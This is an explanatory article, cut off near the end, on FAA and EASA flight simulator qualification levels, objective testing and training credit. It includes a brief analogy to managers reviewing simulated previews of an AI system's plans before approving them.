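# Flight simulator qualification levels and what they imply for trusting simulated previews of AI plans

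## Simulators, qualification levels and training credit

A flight simulation training device (FSTD) is a ground device that an aviation authority has qualified for training, testing or checking pilots. The simplest are little more than an instrument panel with a set of controls. The most elaborate, the full flight simulator (FFS), replicates the flight deck of one aircraft type, moves on a platform to give the pilot a sense of acceleration, and shows a computer-generated view through the windows. Authorities test each device against data from the aircraft and assign it a qualification level. The level largely determines the training credit a pilot can earn, which is the amount of training, testing or checking in the device that counts in place of the same work in the aircraft.

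In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades flight simulators, and its highest grade is Level D. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) maintains the equivalent rules for the EU, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes guidance for authorities everywhere. The FAA oversaw 1,181 devices at the end of 2025, up from 190 in 1990, according to *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

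### A first flight with passengers aboard

A first officer at a US airline who has flown the Boeing 737 for several years needs a new type rating to move to the Airbus A320. A type rating is the entry on a pilot's certificate that permits her to fly that model. She can train and take her test in an A320 simulator. Her first time at the controls of a real A320 can be on a scheduled flight, with passengers in the cabin and a check pilot in the other seat.

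The US federal regulation *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* allows an applicant for a jet type rating to take the entire practical test in a simulator of Level C or higher if the applicant already has enough experience. The rule lists five ways to meet that requirement. One is to hold a type rating on another jet of the same class, so the 737 pilot easily meets the requirement. A pilot who meets none of the five can either perform a short list of tasks in the real aircraft, including a normal takeoff, an instrument approach and a landing, or accept a limitation on the rating. The limitation bars the pilot from serving as captain on the type until they have flown 25 hours supervised by a captain who holds the full rating.

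The airline's own training comes under *Appendix H to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 121 sets the rules for US airlines. A Level C or D simulator can be used for all the flight training and checking that Part 121 requires except the visual inspection of the airplane, the captain's line check and operating experience. A captain must have passed a line check in the preceding 12 months, on at least one flight over a typical part of the airline's routes. Operating experience is the period of supervised flying that introduces a pilot to the new type in service.

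The A320 pilot first flies the aircraft itself during operating experience. She must already hold the ratings for it, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), so the simulator test comes first. A 1995 FAA rule set a minimum of four operating cycles, each a complete flight from takeoff to landing, and required her to fly at least two of them herself. It also required 100 hours of line flying within 120 days of the test or check, to consolidate what she had learned. If she were also new to the airline, she would first have to watch at least two cycles from the observer seat, a requirement the FAA introduced in *Pilot Professional Development* (2020).

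European airlines call the arrangement zero flight time training. BAA Training's *Zero Flight Time Training (ZFTT)*, a course description from a European training company, describes the final step as a four-hour course completed in one day, open only to airline-employed pilots who have already passed the type-rating test. The course removes the need for base training, the session of takeoffs and landings in an aircraft without passengers. An older European text, *Approval of Aeroplane Zero Flight Time Type Rating Training Courses*, required a type-rating instructor to supervise the pilot's first four takeoffs and landings afterwards, and line flying under supervision to start within 15 days.

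So even with the most generous credit, where the simulator replaces the practice flights and the test, pilots still start flying the real aircraft under an experienced pilot's supervision.

### Three separate decisions

An A320 pilot needs three permissions to use a simulator in place of the aircraft, and the simulator's Level D qualification settles only one of them.

The FAA first qualifies the device. A sponsor, the organisation responsible for the simulator (often an airline, training company or manufacturer), requests an evaluation. A team of FAA inspectors and engineers then visits, typically for three days, and checks that the device reproduces the aircraft's behaviour on the ground and in flight to within set tolerances. If it does, GAO explains, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification, which does not concern any particular pilot.

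Training in a Level D simulator earns credit only if the FAA has also approved the course. For airlines, Appendix H sets the course requirements. Instructors must have at least a year's experience, must keep flying or observing airline flights on the same type, and must receive at least four hours of training a year, including training on the simulator's limitations. Each crew must also complete a session of at least four hours that imitates airline work, including one entirely normal flight from pushback at one airport to arrival at another. The FAA's *Advanced Simulation* (1980), the rule that created the appendix, justified the instructor requirements by saying that the most sophisticated simulator "can be of little value" without an experienced, well-trained person to run it.

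The credit an individual pilot receives depends on her previous experience. Under the five experience conditions, two people can take the same course in the same Level C simulator and leave with different privileges. Regulators also accept a lower simulator level for more experienced pilots. In *Advanced Simulation Plan Revisions* (1996), the FAA judged that training a 1,500-hour applicant in a Level C simulator was equal to or better than training a 250-hour commercial pilot in a Level D one. In *Approval of Airplane ZFT Type Rating Training Courses*, Jordan's aviation authority, CARC, asks for 500 flight hours or 100 route sectors when the course uses a Level D simulator, and 1,500 hours or 250 sectors when it uses Level C.

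A simulator's qualification level is one factor in deciding how much training credit a pilot can receive, and a lower level can be enough for a pilot with more experience.

### The families of device

American devices fall into three groups. Aviation training devices are the simplest, and the FAA approves them separately from the other two. The FAA's *Regulatory Relief* (2018) dealt with their definition and their use for keeping instrument skills current. Flight training devices (FTDs) come next. Pilots use them mainly to learn procedures, and most need neither motion nor an outside view. Full flight simulators are the most advanced, and GAO reports that they make up about 73 percent of the FTDs and simulators that the FAA currently qualifies.

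The US scale for FTDs begins at Level 4 because the FAA (2006) left Levels 2 and 3 out of Part 60, the rules that now govern both FTDs and simulators. The 2006 rule listed Levels 4, 5 and 6. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2007) proposed a further level for helicopters, and the scale now reaches Level 7.

Europe has four families of flight simulation training device. The basic instrument training device (BITD) and the flight and navigation procedures trainer (FNPT) are used mostly in the earlier stages of a pilot's training. The European flight training device (FTD) and full flight simulator (FFS) rank above them.

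| Device | Levels | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation training device | Basic, advanced | Practice with instruments and procedures at low cost |
| US FTD | 4 to 7 | Closer reproduction of an aircraft's controls and systems, usually without motion |
| US FFS | A | A full replica flight deck with motion and an outside view |
| | B | Enough fidelity near the ground to credit some takeoffs and landings |
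| | C | A fuller ground and flight environment and quicker response to the controls |
| | D | Daylight scenes, more special effects, and stricter tests of flight dynamics, motion and sound |
| European BITD | None | A student's station for a class of aeroplane, for the procedures of instrument flight |
| European FNPT | I to III | A cockpit for a class or type, with systems that appear to work as in the aircraft |
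| European FTD | 1 to 3 | A full-size replica of one type's panels and controls, with no motion required |
| European FFS | A to D | Motion and an outside view, on a scale close to the American one |

European and American devices with the same level name are not always equivalent. A European FTD Level 3 is a helicopter device that must have a visual system, and it has no fixed place on the American scale. Full flight simulators are similar enough in the two systems that the authorities rely on each other's work. EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)* describes an agreement, signed by the EU and the United States in November 2020, under which each side accepts the other's findings when re-evaluating full flight simulators. This saves operators from duplicate inspections.

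New hardware does not fit these families well. EASA had to apply special conditions drafted by a manufacturer before it could qualify helicopter devices that combine a virtual-reality headset with a reduced-travel motion platform. Part 60 does not mention such headsets, and GAO reports that the FAA has approved some of these devices by allowing deviations from its normal standards. From 30 April 2028, the EU will describe newly qualified devices by 14 features. EASA's draft of the change proposed dropping types and levels from new certificates and supplying an equivalence with the old system, so that training rules that refer to levels would still work.

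### From supplement to substitute

For a long time simulators supplemented flying. The earliest ones the FAA approved were "relatively unsophisticated" (FAA, 1996), and pilots could use them for only a few manoeuvres. The FAA's 1980 rule describes how their use grew. In 1954 the agency let airlines perform all but four of the manoeuvres in a proficiency check in a simulator. Visual systems, which showed pilots a runway, appeared in the late 1960s and let them practise visual approaches and engine failures on takeoff. Amendments in 1973 cut the flying needed to train for an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of US pilot certificate, to about an hour and a half. By 1978 pilots could use an approved simulator for the landings that keep a qualification current.

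The Advanced Simulation Plan of June 1980 turned this piecemeal credit into a three-phase system. Phase I kept the existing credit for landings. Phase II moved transition and upgrade training for experienced pilots into the simulator. Phase III covered everything except work in a stationary airplane, the line check, and line flying. Because Phase III trainees might have little experience, the FAA required much higher realism. Airlines were to advance through the phases by improving the simulators they already owned.

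The plan was partly meant to save money. Fuel was expensive, and the FAA expected full use of the plan to save more than 73 million gallons a year. Safety was the other reason, because training flights were themselves dangerous. US airlines had suffered 67 training accidents since 1962, six of them fatal. Accident statistics also suggested to the agency that crews usually crashed because they mishandled an abnormal situation, often in bad weather, and seldom because they could not fly a manoeuvre. Crews could not safely practise for a thunderstorm or an icy runway in the aircraft. The rule estimated fuel savings for each aircraft type, but its opening case for simulators gave no figure for the "very high percentage" of learning that it claimed transferred to the airplane.

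In the same month the FAA set up the National Simulator Program, which still writes the standards, qualifies the devices and inspects them afterwards. In 1996 the FAA replaced the phases with levels, observing that airlines no longer upgraded step by step and instead bought the level they wanted. Phases I, II and III became Levels B, C and D, and Level A corresponded to the older visual simulator category.

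The technical standards stayed in the airline rules until 2006, so charter operators and others outside Part 121 needed individual exemptions to use advanced simulators. These exemptions multiplied, each with slightly different terms. Part 60 gathered the standards in one place for every user and required sponsors to run a quality management system.

ICAO's manual, Doc 9625, sets out criteria for qualifying these devices. It is guidance, so it has legal force only where an authority writes it into its rules. EASA says it is the first agency in the world to implement elements of the manual, through the 2026 EU regulation. That claim may be overstated, since FAA officials told GAO that their 2016 revision of Part 60 had already brought American rules closer to ICAO's standards.

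### What one grade has to stand for

When the FAA issued Part 60, it said the amount of training and testing allowed in a device was generally "directly proportional" to its qualification level. That policy assumes that a single grade can represent fidelity, which covers how closely a device reproduces the aircraft, the cues that reach the pilot and the surroundings. It also assumes that more fidelity produces better learning. During the same rulemaking, a member of the public asked for statistics showing that simulator training had reduced accidents. The agency answered that it was only setting requirements for the devices, not making anyone use them.

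Airlines had already challenged the first assumption in their comments on the 1996 rule. American Airlines argued that a Level C simulator with a wide, modern visual system could train pilots better than a Level D simulator with an older display, and United said that the two levels used identical flight models. The pilots' union, ALPA, defended Level D for its icing effects, landing illusions and rising terrain. The FAA's own account gave both sides some support. It accepted that some recent Level C simulators might fly exactly like Level D ones, but it did not test them to that standard, so a simulator's level reflected only what had been tested. It also accepted that training programmes were not using Level D's special effects as it had intended, so airlines were paying for fidelity that their pilots hardly used.

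There are three main positions on what should earn training credit. Supporters of fixed levels want one demanding standard that everyone can recognise. The EU's new rules grade each feature separately and offer the option of matching the device to the training task. A third school would base credit on what pilots measurably learn in the device rather than on the device itself.

The same choice arises when a person has to decide whether an AI system may carry out a plan. Suppose the system proposes to move a company's customer records to a new database. It can first run the steps on a copy and show the result to a manager. This is a plan preview, a simulated or predicted account of what the plan would do, shown before approval. The manager needs to know how closely the copy resembles the original, and a grade for the preview tool, such as Level C or Level D, would be a convenient answer. Aviation's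 experience suggests asking what the grader tested, whether the tests covered the features that matter for this plan, and who will be watching when the plan first runs on the real records.

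## How a simulator is tested for a level

A training company that wants a Level D certificate for a new A320 simulator must request that level from the FAA. The company first assembles evidence that the simulator behaves like an A320. After FAA staff review the evidence, an FAA team visits to test the simulator.

### The application

Under Part 60's *Initial qualification requirements* (eCFR), a company requests a simulator's first evaluation from the FAA office responsible for simulators. At the same time, it asks the office that approves its training programme to send a letter of support.

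A manager at the company must also sign a statement that the simulator's performance and handling represent those of the aircraft, that its systems work as the aircraft's do, and that its flight deck has the right layout. The claim about performance and handling covers only the normal operating envelope, the range of speeds, heights and attitudes in which crews ordinarily fly. It must rest on the judgment of a pilot who has flown every task listed for the level being tested. The company picks this pilot, who must be qualified on the aircraft or, if the type is too new for that, on one of similar size and configuration. The statement must note any exceptions, and the FAA can ask for the pilot's name.

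The first person to conclude that the simulator flies like an A320 works for the company that wants the certificate, or at least acts at its request. The FAA requires this conclusion before it evaluates the simulator and makes its own assessment.

### The aircraft data

A simulator is tested against reference data that the FAA calls the validation data package. The package must include the aircraft manufacturer's flight-test data, recorded on instrumented flights. For each manoeuvre, the flight-test plan must set out what the pilot did with the controls, the weather, the starting speed and height, and the aircraft's weight, balance and configuration. Engineers need all of this to recreate the same conditions in the simulator.

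Other organisations may also supply flight-test data if they follow the same methods. The FAA says that inexperienced suppliers often send data that are irrelevant, badly labelled or poorly justified, and that it has had to refuse such submissions. Suppliers may not adjust the data to improve the match with the simulator, but they may correct a known calibration error if they explain how.

### The qualification test guide

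The company puts the aircraft data and the simulator's results side by side in a qualification test guide, a name that American and European authorities both use. EASA's *Certification Specifications for Aeroplane Flight Simulation Training Devices* (2018) defines the guide as a document designed to show that a device's performance and handling are within prescribed limits of the aircraft's.

The guide has an entry for each objective test, which gives the test's purpose, the starting conditions, and instructions for running it by hand and, where the simulator allows, automatically. The entry also includes the tolerances, a copy of the aircraft data with its source, and the simulator's dated results. The company must plot these results so that a reader can easily compare them with the aircraft's, for example by laying one curve over the other.

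The FAA must receive the guide at least 30 days before the evaluation, according to its *Sponsor Checklist*, and must approve it before the evaluation goes ahead. The simplest flight training devices, at Level 4, need no such tests. A company can run the tests at the simulator factory but must then repeat at least a third of them where the training will take place. It must also wait until the whole machine is assembled and working together, so it cannot test the motion platform and the flight model separately and combine the results.

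### How an objective test works

An objective test starts with the simulator set to the conditions of a particular flight test, including the weight, height, speed and flap setting. The test software then applies the control inputs that the test pilot made and records how the simulated aircraft responds. Engineers plot that response over the recording from the real aircraft. The simulator passes the test if its curve stays within the tolerance for the whole manoeuvre.

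Most tests require a full curve over time. For some tests in which the aircraft is in a steady state, the FAA accepts a single reading if that state held from four seconds before the reading to one second after it. Simulators at Levels C and D must be able to run the tests automatically. A person must also be able to fly each test by hand.

The FAA allows tolerances because mathematical models and flight-test measurements are both often inexact. Where the standard gives two tolerances for one quantity, the company may normally use the looser one. Matching a single quantity is not enough. If a test measures the force a pilot needs to hold the control column, the company must also show in the guide that the airspeed, engine power, height and configuration were right, because a simulator could produce the correct force at the wrong speed.

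Passing a test also involves some judgment. The FAA fails a test when the results "clearly fall outside" the tolerance, and its evaluators may consider how the original flight test was flown. When a company cannot match a curve throughout, it must justify the difference by comparing related quantities.

### One test in full

When a pilot pulls the control column back and lets go, the column springs towards neutral, swings past it, and settles after several smaller swings. Engineers call each swing past neutral an overshoot. The FAA requires Level C and D simulators to reproduce this motion as measured in the aircraft during take-off, cruise and landing.

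The FAA describes one acceptable way of judging the match. Its tolerances are as follows:

- The time from release until the column first passes through neutral must be within 10 percent of the aircraft's.
- The first full cycle of swinging after that must be within 20 percent, and the second within 30 percent. In general the nth cycle has a tolerance of 10(n + 1) percent.
- The size of every overshoot must be within a fixed margin, equal to 10 percent of the aircraft's first overshoot.
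- The number of significant overshoots must be the same to within one. An overshoot is significant if it is larger than 5 percent of the distance the column was first moved.

Suppose the test crew moved the aircraft's column 100 millimetres in cruise and released it. The readings below are invented, but the allowed ranges follow from the FAA's tolerances. The aircraft's first overshoot was 50 millimetres, so each overshoot in the simulator may differ from the matching one in the aircraft by up to 5 millimetres.

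| Measurement | Aircraft | Allowed range | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first pass neutral (s) | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.23** |
| First full cycle (s) | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Second full cycle (s) | 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| First overshoot (mm) | 50 | 45 to 55 | 46 | **40** | 50 |
| Second overshoot (mm) | 25 | 20 to 30 | 21 | **16** | 25 |
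| Third overshoot (mm) | 12 | 7 to 17 | 10 | **6** | 12 |
| Fourth overshoot (mm) | 6 | 1 to 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Overshoots larger than 5 mm | 4 | 3 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Result | | | Pass | Fail | Fail, narrowly |

Simulator 1 passes although its column settles sooner than the aircraft's. Its fourth overshoot is too small to count, so it has three significant overshoots and the aircraft has four. The standard allows a difference of one.

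In Simulator 2 the timing is good, but the column loses energy too quickly and its first three overshoots are too small. A technician would probably adjust the system that produces the control forces and rerun the test.

Simulator 3 is about 15 percent slow throughout. It fails only the first measurement, at 0.23 seconds against a limit of 0.22, because the tolerance doubles for the next measurement and widens again after that. The evaluators would have to decide whether 0.23 seconds is clearly outside the limit.

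Some controls return to neutral without swinging past it. For these, testers measure only the time the control takes to get 90 percent of the way back, which must be within 10 percent of the aircraft's time.

The FAA accepts another method for aircraft with hydraulically powered controls and artificial feel. The tester moves the control through its full travel three times, taking about 100 seconds, then 8 to 12 seconds, then 3 to 5 seconds. The extra force that the faster movements need compared with the slow one must match the aircraft's to within 2 pounds or 10 percent.

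The company with the A320 simulator might not need either method. The A320 has a sidestick instead of a column, and the FAA drops some handling tests if the simulator uses the aircraft's own hardware, giving a sidestick as its example. The company would then have to state that the part meets the manufacturer's specifications.

### The visit and the pilots' assessment

Once the FAA has accepted the test guide, it normally sets a date for the evaluation within ten working days. The company must provide any special equipment the FAA asks for during the three-day visit, such as light meters, sound analysers and devices for measuring control forces. It must also provide someone who knows both the aircraft and the simulator, such as an instructor who has flown the type.

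The team runs objective tests from the guide, and an FAA pilot flies the simulator to assess it subjectively. The pilot judges whether the simulator can perform each required task, whether its controls, instruments and systems work correctly, and whether it keeps working properly over a typical training session. The tasks run from starting the engines to parking, and include responding to engine fires and loss of cabin pressure and landing with the flaps stuck. EASA also requires both kinds of testing, which it calls "validation tests" and "functions and subjective tests".

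Neither the company nor the FAA can pass a simulator on numbers alone, partly because a simulator cannot exactly reproduce an aircraft's motion. It has no room to accelerate forwards for the length of a runway. It moves forward briefly and then tilts nose-up, so that gravity presses the pilot into the seat as acceleration would. The real aircraft does not make this rotation, so the engineers have to keep it small.

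The FAA's motion tests measure whether the platform's hardware works as designed and how its movement relates to the movement the flight model calls for. Engineers also record the platform's motion during a set of manoeuvres important to training, but no tolerance applies to these recordings. The FAA leaves the final tuning to pilots flying the simulator. A Level D certificate therefore relies more on a few people's impressions for motion than it does for control forces or take-off distances.

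The subjective assessment also covers only a sample of tasks. Under FAA guidance, the evaluators need not fly every task on the simulator's list of qualified tasks, so the company's pilot may be the only person who has tried some of them before the certificate is issued.

If an objective test fails, the team can repeat it or allow the company to amend the guide. The FAA can also grant a lower level, such as Level C for a simulator that fails only the sound tests for Level D.

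### What the certificate records

The Statement of Qualification names the company, the simulator's level, the aircraft's make, model and series, and the configuration that the simulator represents, such as its engines and navigation equipment. It also refers to the list of tasks for that level and notes any the simulator is not qualified for. The FAA's examples of tasks that might be excluded are windshear training and circling approaches, in which a pilot lines up with one runway and lands on another.

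The Statement must also mention any deviations. A company or manufacturer can ask the FAA to waive part of the standard if it can show that the simulator will be just as good without that part or that the change will not harm the simulator's fidelity. An approved deviation becomes a permanent part of the basis for the simulator's certificate.

The company then adds the results that FAA staff witnessed to its test guide, which becomes the master guide and the reference for repeat evaluations. Those evaluations generally use the standard that was in force when the simulator first qualified. The FAA revised its standards in *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), but older simulators kept their original standard except for certain training tasks. Two A320 simulators can therefore both be certified Level D after passing different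 tests, and an instructor would have to look up when each one qualified to know which tests it passed.

### What separates the four levels

The requirements for each level fill a long table in the FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), a reference copy of the rule. The main differences for aeroplane simulators are these:

| Feature | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | At least three directions: pitch, roll and up-and-down | Same as A | Six directions, adding yaw, side-to-side and fore-and-aft | Same as C |
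| Response delay, compared with the aircraft | Up to 300 milliseconds | Up to 300 milliseconds | Up to 100 milliseconds for motion and instruments, 120 for the outside view | Same as C |
| Ground handling | Turns within the runway, and adequate control after a crosswind landing | Adds ground effect, touchdown forces, braking and reverse thrust | Adds gusting crosswinds, six runway conditions, and brake and tyre failures | Same as C |
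| Control feel | No measured match required | No measured match required | Must match recordings from the aircraft | Same as C |
| Sound | Level D's sound tolerances do not apply | Same as A | Same as A | Must meet measured tolerances |
| Normal landings | None | Recurrent training only | All training | All training |

Ground effect is the change in an aircraft's lift and drag close to the runway. It makes landing feel different from any other part of the flight. Level A simulators do not need to reproduce it, which helps explain why pilots earn no landing credit in them.

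The response delay matters because pilots correct their own errors continuously. If the nose rises late after a pull on the column, a pilot may pull again and overcorrect. The FAA also specifies the order of the cues. The platform should start to move before the outside view changes, and the instruments must not react before the platform does.

Most of the differences in the table fall between Levels B and C. Level C simulators must also show three airports in their navigation database, where Levels A and B need one, and must model ice building up on the wings and engines. The differences between Levels C and D are smaller and harder to notice from the pilot's seat. Level D requires a fuller model of the air around the aircraft, including the effects of high speed at altitude, engine thrust on the control surfaces, and the structure bending in flight. It also requires stricter evidence on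 sound.

To test sound, engineers compare the simulator's noise level with the aircraft's in a series of narrow frequency bands from 50 to 16,000 hertz. They must also keep the simulator's own cooling fans and hydraulic pumps quiet enough not to mask the aircraft's sounds. For vibration, they plot how strongly the flight deck shakes at each frequency and pay most attention to the dominant frequencies. The FAA notes that a heavy stall buffet and a barely perceptible one caused by the flaps can differ by a factor of 1,000 on such a plot.

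### When there are no flight-test data

Manufacturers cannot always provide flight-test results. The FAA cites technical obstacles and high costs as reasons, and it may accept other evidence, including predictions, engineering simulations, pilots' operating manuals and public sources.

New aircraft are the most common difficulty, because airlines begin training crews months before the first aircraft enters service, while the manufacturer's final data usually arrive well after it. The FAA can give a simulator an interim qualification based on predicted data confirmed by a limited set of flight tests. The manufacturer must describe its prediction method, and the FAA suggests showing how well it worked on an earlier aircraft model. Interim status normally ends after two years, and the company must apply for a full qualification within a year of the final data's release.

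If a manufacturer offers an existing aircraft with the same engine at a different thrust rating, the old flight tests may no longer apply. The FAA generally requires new flight-test data if the thrust is at least 5 percent above a rating that has already been tested, or at least 15 percent below the lowest tested rating. It makes an exception for an increase if flight tests have confirmed that the aircraft's flight characteristics stay the same.

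For smaller changes, the manufacturer may use an engineering simulation. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Aeroplane Flight Simulation Training Devices* (2020) define this as an integrated set of mathematical models of a specific aircraft configuration, which the manufacturer typically uses for design, development and certification. Authorities must review the simulation before accepting its output, and the FAA sets further conditions. The simulation must start from a model that flight tests have fully validated, the change must be incremental, and the manufacturer must show that its earlier predictions were correct. The manufacturer also needs an engineering simulator with a real flight deck that pilots can fly by hand.

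The FAA generally allows a training simulator only 40 percent of the usual margin when the reference comes from an engineering simulation. In the control column test, the 10 percent allowed for the first pass through neutral would shrink to 4 percent, narrowing the acceptable range from 0.18–0.22 seconds to about 0.192–0.208 seconds. Simulator 1, which passed at 0.21 seconds, would fall outside that range. It could still pass if the company adequately explained the larger error.

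The tolerance is stricter for engineering data because the training simulator and the reference run essentially the same models. EASA calls this kind of comparison an essential match, in which any difference should be negligible. The FAA attributes the remaining differences to factors such as processors, rounding and the order in which the software performs its calculations. A close match therefore shows that the company has installed the manufacturer's model correctly, but it adds no independent evidence that the model is right about the aircraft. Whether it is right depends on the flight tests behind the original model and on how much the changed aircraft differs from the one tested.

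### What a match leaves open

A match with real flight data can be misleading in ways that the simulator's certificate doesn't show. One example is what EASA calls closed-loop testing, in which software continually adjusts the inputs to make the simulator follow a target response. The method has legitimate uses, since a test pilot's small corrections and gusts of wind are hard to reproduce exactly. But if the software has to make large corrections, the simulator can match the aircraft's response even though its flight model is wrong. The FAA therefore requires the test guide to list every quantity that the software controls or constrains during a test, so that an inspector can check whether the software contributed to the match.

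A second limit is that the tests cover a finite set of manoeuvres. The FAA forbids companies to program a simulator to be correct only at the tested points, and it normally requires tests at weights and balances typical of ordinary operations. These rules make it reasonable to trust the simulator between the tested points, but not beyond them. The 2016 rule added standards for stalls and other extreme situations after the FAA found that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft adequately in those situations.

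Manufacturers collect most of their reference data on the first configuration of a new aircraft type, with one kind of engine, and use it for every simulator of that type. The FAA also lists differences between individual aircraft as a typical weakness of sound recordings. So a simulator can match its data closely and still differ slightly from the aircraft a given pilot will fly.

These tests all compare the simulator with the aircraft, so none of them measures whether a pilot learns more in a simulator with a 100-millisecond delay than in one with a 300-millisecond delay. When the FAA introduced Part 60 in 2006, it justified the standards by saying that training is most effective when the device closely matches the aircraft's performance and handling. The test guide can show how close the match is, but testing the claim about training requires studies of pilots.

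## The case for fixed levels

A regulator has to decide how much simulator time to credit before anyone has measured exactly what pilots learn in each device. Regulators have traditionally used a small set of ranked levels. The regulator sets the technical requirements for each level once, tests every simulator against them, and bases its training rules on the levels. People who favour this system argue that everyone in the industry can understand what a level means, that no company can negotiate easier requirements for itself, and that an airline buying a simulator knows in advance what training it can do there.

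*AC 121-14C*, the FAA's 1980 circular for airlines, allowed the agency to approve more training and checking for more sophisticated simulators. The level set only the maximum, and the amount approved for an airline depended on its training programme and on the simulator's results in its evaluations.

### A grade that anyone can read

Levels are easy to interpret because each one includes everything below it. The FAA's *AC 120-40B*, an older circular on simulator approval, describes four levels of increasing complexity, each with all the features of the one before. A rule can therefore require "Level C or higher", and everyone knows which simulators qualify. An examiner who has never seen a particular A320 simulator can tell from its certificate whether a jet type-rating test can take place there.

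Fixed levels rank simulators in advance, whereas separate grades for each of 14 features can leave two simulators impossible to rank. If one has a better outside view and the other has better motion, neither ranks higher overall, and a rule would have to name a minimum grade for every feature that matters. The drawback of fixed levels is that a simulator can earn nothing extra for exceeding its level in one feature. American Airlines complained of this in 1996 about a Level C simulator with an excellent visual system.

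One grade can also serve many users. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the FAA approve a single device for several airlines, which can all rely on the same qualification, though each still needs its own approved programme. Other countries' rules, such as Jordan's, refer to the same letter grades.

### A bar that companies cannot bargain over

American experience with the simplest devices shows what can happen without a fixed standard. The FAA approves aviation training devices (ATDs) outside Part 60, through letters of authorization to their manufacturers, and said in 2016 that it had done so for more than 30 years. *What the Part 141 Modernization Report Could Mean for Flight Simulators* (2026), by the ATD manufacturer Redbird, reports that some letters allowed more credit than the regulations did, and that the FAA had to withdraw the extra credit. The FAA's *Aviation Training Device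 Credit for Pilot Certification* (2016) then proposed changing the regulations to let pilots count up to 20 hours in an ATD toward an instrument rating.

Local FAA offices still interpret which tasks a school may credit on a particular ATD. The National Flight Training Alliance (NFTA), an industry group, argues that schools in different regions can receive different approvals for identical hardware. Redbird, a manufacturer with an interest in wider approvals, repeats the complaint but does not say how often this happens. Still, separate offices judging one device at a time could plausibly reach different answers.

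Under a system of levels, an airline that wants more credit for its simulator has to persuade the authority to change the rule for everyone. Airlines did this in the 1990s, when they petitioned the FAA to accept Level C simulators for more co-pilot training. The FAA agreed in 1996 and opened Level C simulators to co-pilots' initial and upgrade training, so every airline that had one could benefit.

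The FAA can approve deviations from the technical standard, so a manufacturer can negotiate how its device meets a level, but not how much credit the level earns.

### What the levels earn in the United States

Most of the credit that depends on a simulator's level is in the airline rules. Appendix H in the Code of Federal Regulations lists what Levels B, C and D can replace. Level A receives no credit under that appendix, although airlines can use it for some manoeuvres that other appendices list.

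Part 61 governs pilot certificates and ratings generally. The table draws on its section on type-rating tests and on two eCFR pages, *Recent flight experience*, which sets out how pilots stay current, and *Pilot qualification*, the equivalent rule for airline crews. The limits on instrument hours come from CFI Notebook's *Instrument Rating Aeronautical Experience Checklist*, a copy of the rule for flight instructors. The FAA confirms the 40-hour total in a legal interpretation. Redbird cites the 100-hour limit in the last row. A Part 142 centre is a training company that the FAA has certified under Part 142 of its rules.

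| What the pilot needs | Device that counts | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline pilots** | | |
| Three takeoffs and landings every 90 days | FFS Level B or higher | FAA approval of the simulator |
| Training in night takeoffs and landings | FFS Level B or higher | Approved airline programme |
| Landings in a proficiency check | FFS Level B or higher | Not landings that use an enhanced vision system |
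| All other flight training and checking | FFS Level C or D | Not the inspection of the aircraft, the line check or supervised line flying |
| Practical test for the airline transport pilot certificate | FFS Level C or D | Not the inspection of the aircraft |
| **Pilots generally** | | |
| Entire type-rating test for a jet | FFS Level C or higher | Enough experience, or a limitation on the rating |
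| Three takeoffs and landings every 90 days | FFS or FTD approved for landings | Course at a Part 142 centre |
| The same at night | FFS approved for takeoffs and landings | Course at a Part 142 centre, with the outside view set to night |
| Six instrument approaches and related tasks every six months | Any FFS, FTD or ATD | Device represents the right category of aircraft |
| 40 hours of instrument time for an instrument rating | FFS or FTD | Up to 30 hours at a Part 142 centre, or 20 elsewhere |
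| | ATD | Up to 20 hours in an advanced device, or 10 in a basic one |
| Flight hours for the airline transport pilot certificate | FFS or FTD | Up to 100 hours |

Many of these rules don't depend on the simulator's level. An hour in a Level A simulator, a Level D simulator or a flight training device counts equally toward an instrument rating. A pilot can count ten more hours by training at a Part 142 centre, so here the school matters more than the simulator's level.

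The type-rating test depends on both the level and the pilot. Besides a type rating on another jet of the same class, the Code of Federal Regulations accepts any of four kinds of experience for a test entirely in a simulator:

- 1,000 hours in two different jets of that class
- appointment by the US armed forces as captain of such a jet
- 500 hours in the type itself
- 2,000 hours in total, including 500 in turbine-powered aeroplanes of that class

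### One pilot in four simulators

The 737 first officer moving to the A320 qualifies through her existing type rating. If her airline could send her to an A320 simulator of any level, that level would determine where she did each stage of her training.

| Stage | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures and other permitted work away from the runway | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator |
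| Training in night takeoffs and landings | Aircraft | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator |
| Training in daytime takeoffs and landings | Aircraft | Aircraft | Simulator | Simulator |
| Landings in a proficiency check | Aircraft | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator |
| Type-rating test | Partly in the aircraft | Partly in the aircraft | Simulator | Simulator |
| Supervised flying in service | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |
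| Landings every 90 days afterwards | Aircraft | Simulator | Simulator | Simulator |

The pilot could do one of the seven stages entirely in a Level A simulator, four in a Level B, and six in a Level C or D. The airline gains most from moving from Level B to Level C, because it no longer has to take an A320 out of service for her training and test. An airline can work this out before it buys anything, which is what supporters mean by a known return.

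When the FAA proposed more simulator credit in 1995, it aimed to cut airlines' unnecessary training costs while keeping an equivalent level of safety.

However, a US airline now gains no extra credit under Appendix H by buying Level D instead of Level C. In the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, Level C credit depended on the pilot's experience, while Level D credit covered nearly everything. In a legal interpretation of the older rules, the FAA gave the example of a hypothetical commercial pilot who lacked the experience for an airline transport pilot certificate. He could not train exclusively in a Level C simulator and had to fly some manoeuvres in the aircraft. The present wording, which puts Levels C and D in a single list, comes from a 2020 FAA rule, later amended. An airline may still prefer Level D for its sound and its fuller flight model.

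### Zero flight time training

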